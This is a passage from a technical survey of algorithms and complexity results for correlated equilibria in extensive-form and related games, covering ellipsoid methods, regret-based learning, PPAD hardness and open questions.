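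The dual program therefore has 60 variables, each a non-negative weight on a deviation such as "when told C, play D". A solution to the dual is a set of weights that makes the total weighted gain from deviating at least 1 at every profile. If such weights existed, the total gain would be positive under every distribution, and the game would have no correlated equilibrium. Since every finite game has one, the dual has no solution. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run a solver on it anyway, and call their method "ellipsoid against hope".

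The ellipsoid method keeps an ellipsoid that contains every solution, if there are any, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method cuts away the half where the constraint fails and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. After polynomially many cuts, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution.

For each cut, the method needs a violated constraint, and it cannot check a billion profiles to find one. It instead constructs a distribution under which the total weighted gain is exactly zero. The average of the constraints under this distribution demands a gain of at least 1, so the centre violates it. To construct the distribution, let y(p,p′) be the weight on a player's switch from p to p′, and choose probabilities x for that player's strategies so that

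Σ_p x(p)·y(p,p′) = x(p′)·Σ_q y(p′,q) for every strategy p′.

The probability flowing into each strategy then equals the probability flowing out, so the gains and losses cancel whatever the other players do. In Chicken, suppose player 1's switch from C to D has weight 2 and the switch from D to C has weight 1. The balanced probabilities are 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so the flow in each direction is 2/3. Each player's probabilities depend only on that player's own weights, so the players can randomise independently.

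When the method stops, the averaged constraints that produced its cuts have no common solution. By duality, some mixture of the corresponding independent distributions is a correlated equilibrium. A small linear program with one variable per cut finds the weights of the mixture.

Two cuts can be enough to find an equilibrium in Chicken. Suppose the first centre has weight 1 on player 1's switch from D to C and on both of player 2's switches. In the balanced distribution, player 1 always plays C and player 2 plays C or D with equal probability. A second centre, with the players exchanged, gives the distribution in which player 2 always plays C and player 1 randomizes equally. Neither distribution is an equilibrium, because the player who randomizes would gain by playing D whenever C is drawn. But mixing the two distributions equally gives the equilibrium that two-sided column generation also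 found in Chicken, with (C,C) played half the time.

### Finding one EFCE in a game tree

A player in a game tree may have exponentially many strategies, but the triggers of an EFCE need only polynomially many incentive constraints. *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (Huang and von Stengel, 2008) uses this to extend the method. The dual now has a weight for each trigger and a scaled plan for what the deviator does afterwards. The balanced distribution becomes a behaviour strategy for each player, computed from the root down.

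Take the earlier game in which player 1 chooses Out or In and then, after In, plays Chicken. Suppose the dual gives weight 1 to each of these deviations by player 1:

- when told Out, play In and then D;
- when told In, play Out;
- when told C after In, play D;
- when told D after In, play C.

At the first information set, the flows between Out and In balance if each has probability 1/2. At the second, the sequence InC loses probability through deviations to Out and to InD, and gains it only from InD, so balance requires 2·x(InC) = x(InD). These two probabilities must add up to 1/2, the probability of In, so x(InC) is 1/6 and x(InD) is 1/3. Player 1 therefore chooses In with probability 1/2 and then plays C with probability 1/3. With this strategy, the total weighted gain is zero against any strategy of player 2.

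This argument still holds with chance moves and additional players, because each player's payoff is linear in their own realisation plan when the others' strategies are fixed. It also holds even if V is larger than Ξ, because the result is a mixture of independent strategies, which a mediator can always carry out by picking one component and drawing the contents of every envelope from it.

Rounding in the original method could leave a distribution that satisfied the incentive constraints only approximately. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2015), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, solved this problem by using a single profile for each cut. If the expected weighted gain is zero, the algorithm can fix the players' strategies one at a time without raising the gain. It ends with a profile whose gain is zero or less, which violates the constraint for that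 profile. The final equilibrium is an exact mixture of polynomially many profiles.

Cheval and colleagues also list polynomial-time algorithms for finding one AFCE and one equilibrium of each coarse kind. These results depend on an equilibrium always existing. If the mediator is not allowed to randomise, an AFCE need not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete even in two-player games without chance moves.

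### No control over which equilibrium results

Single-profile cuts can lead to a different equilibrium. In the first Chicken cut, player 1 played C and player 2 chose C or D with equal probability. The weighted gain is 1 at (C,C) and −1 at (C,D), so Jiang and Leyton-Brown's version would use (C,D). This profile is a Nash equilibrium, so the method could stop there with a total payoff of 9, while the mixture found above has the best possible total of 10.5.

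We could try to add the requirement that the total payoff be at least t. The dual then has another weight w, and its constraint at each profile becomes

weighted gain + w·(t − total payoff) ≥ 1.

A balanced distribution still makes the first term zero, but if its total payoff is well below t, the constraint may hold, in which case there is no cut. The method would have to find a profile with a high total payoff and little gain from deviating. This is the coordination problem that makes the best equilibrium NP-hard to find.

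An algorithm that only has to find some EFCE may return one with a much lower total payoff than the best EFCE. In the signalling game between the student and the professor, refusing everyone is an EFCE with a total payoff of 6, although the best EFCE has a total of 10.

### Players who learn from regret

Players can also reach an approximate EFCE by playing the game repeatedly, without a mediator. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) defined trigger regret for this purpose. It is the most a player could have gained in total over past rounds by following their past strategies until a particular trigger and then switching to a fixed plan.

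Suppose two players play Chicken 100 times, and the outcome is (C,C) in 60 rounds, (C,D) in 20 and (D,C) in 20. Player 1 played C in 80 rounds and earned 60·6 + 20·2 = 400 in them. Playing D instead would have earned 60·7 = 420, so the regret is 20, or 0.2 per round over all 100 rounds. Deviating from the earlier plan, which recommended the three outcomes with the same frequencies, gains the same amount. In general, if no player's average trigger regret exceeds ε, the record of past play is an EFCE up to an error of ε.

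To keep this regret low, each player runs a regret minimiser over the possible deviations. In every round, the minimiser outputs a weighted set of deviations, and the player uses a strategy that those deviations leave unchanged overall, as in the method of Huang and von Stengel. The player's payoff then equals the payoff from the weighted deviations. If these deviations do nearly as well as the best fixed deviation in hindsight, so does the player. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, whereas in the earlier algorithms a central mediator adjusts a whole correlation plan.

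*Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) simplified the algorithm and showed that the error after T rounds shrinks like 1/√T, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. Two later papers by Anagnostides, Farina and others obtained faster rates when all players use the same kind of algorithm. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) achieved T^(−3/4), which takes about 22 times as many rounds for the same reduction. *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) achieved log T/T, which takes slightly more than 10 times as many.

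The players have no common objective, so the equilibrium they approach depends on how they start and which algorithms they use. In Chicken, they may settle on (C,D) and never reach an equilibrium with a higher total payoff.

### Why the NFCE is different

According to Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, the ellipsoid method works in game trees if each deviation is a linear function of the player's strategy. These deviations define the linear correlated equilibria, which lie between the NFCE and the EFCE. The method also works if the deviations are polynomials of a fixed degree. In both cases, a polynomial number of coefficients describes each deviation.

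In an NFCE, a deviation can be any function that replaces each whole strategy with another. In the game with 20 parallel information sets, player 1 has more than a million strategies and can choose a separate replacement for each. The dual therefore has exponentially many variables, so the ellipsoid method takes too long.

The corresponding measure for a learner is swap regret, the most a player could have gained by replacing every past use of each strategy with some other strategy. Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs about N/ε² rounds to reduce average swap regret to ε, where N is the number of strategies. In 2024, Peng and Rubinstein, and independently Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, reduced this to roughly (log N)^(1/ε) rounds. In a tree where the player's decision problem has d leaves, log N is at most about d, so the bound becomes d^(1/ε), with logarithmic factors in the exponent.

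For any fixed ε, this bound is polynomial in the size of the tree, so the method is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for the NFCE. But halving ε roughly doubles the exponent. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows from d^10 at an error of 0.1 to d^100 at an error of 0.01. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), whose running time is also polynomial in 1/ε, would scale far better as ε shrinks.

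Anagnostides and colleagues proved that learning alone cannot provide one. They constructed decision trees in which no learner can bring its average swap regret below ε within

exp(c·min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

rounds, for some constant c > 0. In these trees, the learner picks one of k branches, the environment picks one of n observations, and the learner replies with one of two moves. The adversary rewards strategies that resemble ones it has drawn at random. Two random strategies usually agree on only about half of their replies, so the learner cannot guess a rewarded strategy before the adversary first uses it.

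The bound applies to a learner that faces an adversary, even if the learner has unlimited computing power. An algorithm that knows the whole game could find an equilibrium in some other way.

### An exact NFCE is no harder than a Nash equilibrium

An NFCE always exists, so deciding whether there is one is trivial, and complexity theorists use a different class, PPAD, for the task of finding one. PPAD contains search problems that reduce to following a path in a directed graph. Each node has at most one edge in and one edge out, so a path with a known start must end somewhere. The graph may be exponentially large, so following the path step by step can take exponential time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a table is PPAD-complete, meaning it is in PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem there. Most researchers believe that such problems have no polynomial-time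 algorithm.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* shows that this class contains the problem of finding one exact NFCE, for any number of players with perfect recall and with chance moves. Cheval and colleagues had previously placed the multiplayer problem only in FixP, a class that covers exact Nash equilibria with irrational probabilities. The new algorithm has four steps:

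1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies, with an extremely small error ε. This is the only step that needs the power of PPAD.
2. Turn each player's behaviour strategy into a mixture of at most d_i + 1 pure strategies, where d_i adds up the number of moves minus one over all of player i's information sets.
3. Combine the mixtures one player at a time. After each addition, drop profiles and adjust the remaining probabilities so that the gain from every possible deviation stays the same.
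4. Solve a linear program for new probabilities on the remaining profiles that make the incentive constraints hold exactly.

The last step always succeeds because the numbers in the game have limited precision. For any small set of profiles, the smallest achievable value of the largest gain is either zero or at least η, a threshold calculated from the game's payoffs and chance probabilities. The first step uses an ε below η, so the smallest value must be zero.

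The result uses at most 1 + Σ d_i(d_i + 1) profiles. In the game with 20 parallel information sets, d₁ is 20 and d₂ is 19, so 801 of the about 21 million profiles are enough. For two players, a smaller bound of (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) holds, which is 420 here. So every game tree with perfect recall has an NFCE with a short description, even though the best NFCE in some multiplayer games must mix over exponentially many profiles.

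### A hardness proof that depends on a size limit

The same paper proves that finding an exact NFCE in two-player game trees is PPAD-complete if the equilibrium may use only a limited number of strategy pairs. The limit is either (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) or the larger of this number and ⌊|V|²/36⌋, where |V| is the number of nodes in the tree.

The proof starts from an r × r game whose Nash equilibrium is hard to find. A public coin toss decides whether the players play this game or a matching game. In the matching game, each player picks one of m labels by choosing its binary digits one at a time. Player 1 wins if the labels match, and otherwise player 2 wins.

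In any NFCE of the combined game, a player who has read their whole strategy must still consider all m of the opponent's labels equally likely. Otherwise, they could improve their chances in the matching game. The distribution therefore needs at least m² strategy pairs. If the limit is only slightly higher than m², few pairs are left to correlate the moves in the table, so those moves must be nearly independent. The players' overall probabilities for those moves then form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table.

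With r = 10, the proof uses 8,192 labels. It needs at least 67.1 million pairs, and the first limit allows 67.3 million. The resulting strategies for the table form an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of about 0.033, below the 0.1 that the proof requires.

Without the limit on the number of strategy pairs, it is easy to find an NFCE of these games. A linear program finds a correlated equilibrium of the table, and the two labels can be drawn independently and uniformly. Neither player then has a reason to deviate in either part, and the distribution uses at most r²·m² strategy pairs, which is still polynomial. The proof therefore shows that finding an NFCE with very few strategy pairs is hard, but gives no evidence that finding an arbitrary NFCE is hard. It also uses a chance move, so it does not cover two-player games without chance.

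### Hardness beyond game trees

A hardness result for a broader class of games allows any polynomial number of profiles. In a polytope game, each player picks a point in a polytope, and the payoff is linear in that point when the others' choices are fixed. Game trees with perfect recall are a special case, with realisation plans as the points. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) proved in October that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete. The same group had earlier shown only that correlated equilibria of a related class of games are at least as hard to compute as the fixed points of contractions, which are functions that bring points closer together.

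The proof starts with a function f whose approximate fixed points, the points that f barely moves, are PPAD-hard to find. Player 1 picks a point x and tries to match the point y that player 2 picks, while player 2 tries to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point.

A correlated equilibrium yields something weaker than a fixed point. Each recommended x must be the average of the y's recommended with it, and each recommended y must be the average of f(x) over the x's recommended with it. Every recommended x is therefore a weighted average of the values of f at recommended x's. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set of points with this property a fixed set. For f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the points 0 and 1 form a fixed set because f swaps them, although the only fixed point is 1/2.

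To recover a fixed point, the proof replaces f with a function that moves each point x only a fraction α of the way towards f(x). With α = 0.1, the replacement for the function above sends 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 0.9, so 0 and 1 no longer form a fixed set. A single value of α excludes short cycles like this one, but not every fixed set. The proof therefore combines several values of α and requires the same averaging weights to work for all of them. If the set has few enough points, at least one of them must be close to a fixed point of f. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied this argument, and the human researchers then simplified it.

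The hardness results for finding one correlated equilibrium cover the following cases, where C is any fixed number and c is a positive constant that may depend on C.

| Games | Allowed gain from deviating | Condition on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player game trees with perfect recall | Zero | No more strategy pairs than one of the two limits above |
| Two players who each pick a point in a d-dimensional cube, with payoffs concave and quadratic in their own point | d^(−c) | At most d^C profiles |
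| Polytope games with a constant number of players and a description of N bits | 2^(−poly(N)) | At most N^C profiles |
| The same polytope games, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds | N^(−c) | At most N^C profiles |

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that a standard PPAD-complete problem about circuits stays hard even if a small fraction of the gates may fail. OpenAI has announced a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues state their result as conditional on the conjecture.

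A polynomial-time algorithm can list only polynomially many profiles, so the limit N^C is much less restrictive than the limits for game trees. The third row rules out an algorithm that is polynomial in N and in the number of digits of accuracy, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. It does not rule out an FPTAS, which may use more profiles as the required accuracy increases.

### What could still work for game trees

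None of these results rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one NFCE in a game tree, even with many players and chance moves. The polytopes in the October proof contain extra variables and constraints that approximate the squares in the payoffs, and realisation plans may not be able to reproduce those variables and constraints. Anagnostides and colleagues list the complexity of this problem for extensive-form games as open.

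*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an FPTAS for finding an NFCE in sequential games where the players move simultaneously at each stage and everyone sees the current state and all past moves. With S states, H stages, n players and at most A moves per player, the algorithm finds an NFCE up to an error of ε in time S·(AH/ε)^O(n), times a factor polynomial in the length of the input numbers.

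The algorithm works backwards from the last stage, but it has to choose the equilibrium at each state carefully. Suppose player 1 can stop for a payoff of 5/4 or continue to a game where the players want to choose the same concert. Player 1 gets 2 if they both choose Bach and 1 if they both choose Stravinsky. If the mediator picks the concert by tossing a coin, player 1 gets 3/2 on average by continuing. But if player 1 reads "Stravinsky" before deciding whether to continue, player 1 will stop, because 5/4 is more than 1.

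To avoid this, the algorithm uses equilibria in which a player's expected payoff is nearly the same whatever the recommendation. It finds them by trying a grid of possible payoffs and solving a linear program for each. It then draws the recommendations at different states independently, so a player who reads them all in advance learns almost nothing about the value of continuing.

Drawing recommendations independently at different states also limits the method. Under this restriction, finding an approximate NFCE is PPAD-hard even with two stages. This holds with many players at an error of about 1/n, and with three players at an exponentially small error.

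The algorithm also relies on every player seeing the current state, so that it can solve what follows each state separately. In a game tree with hidden information, one information set may contain nodes from several parts of the tree, so the algorithm cannot solve those parts on their own. Whether an FPTAS for the NFCE exists is open even for two-player game trees.
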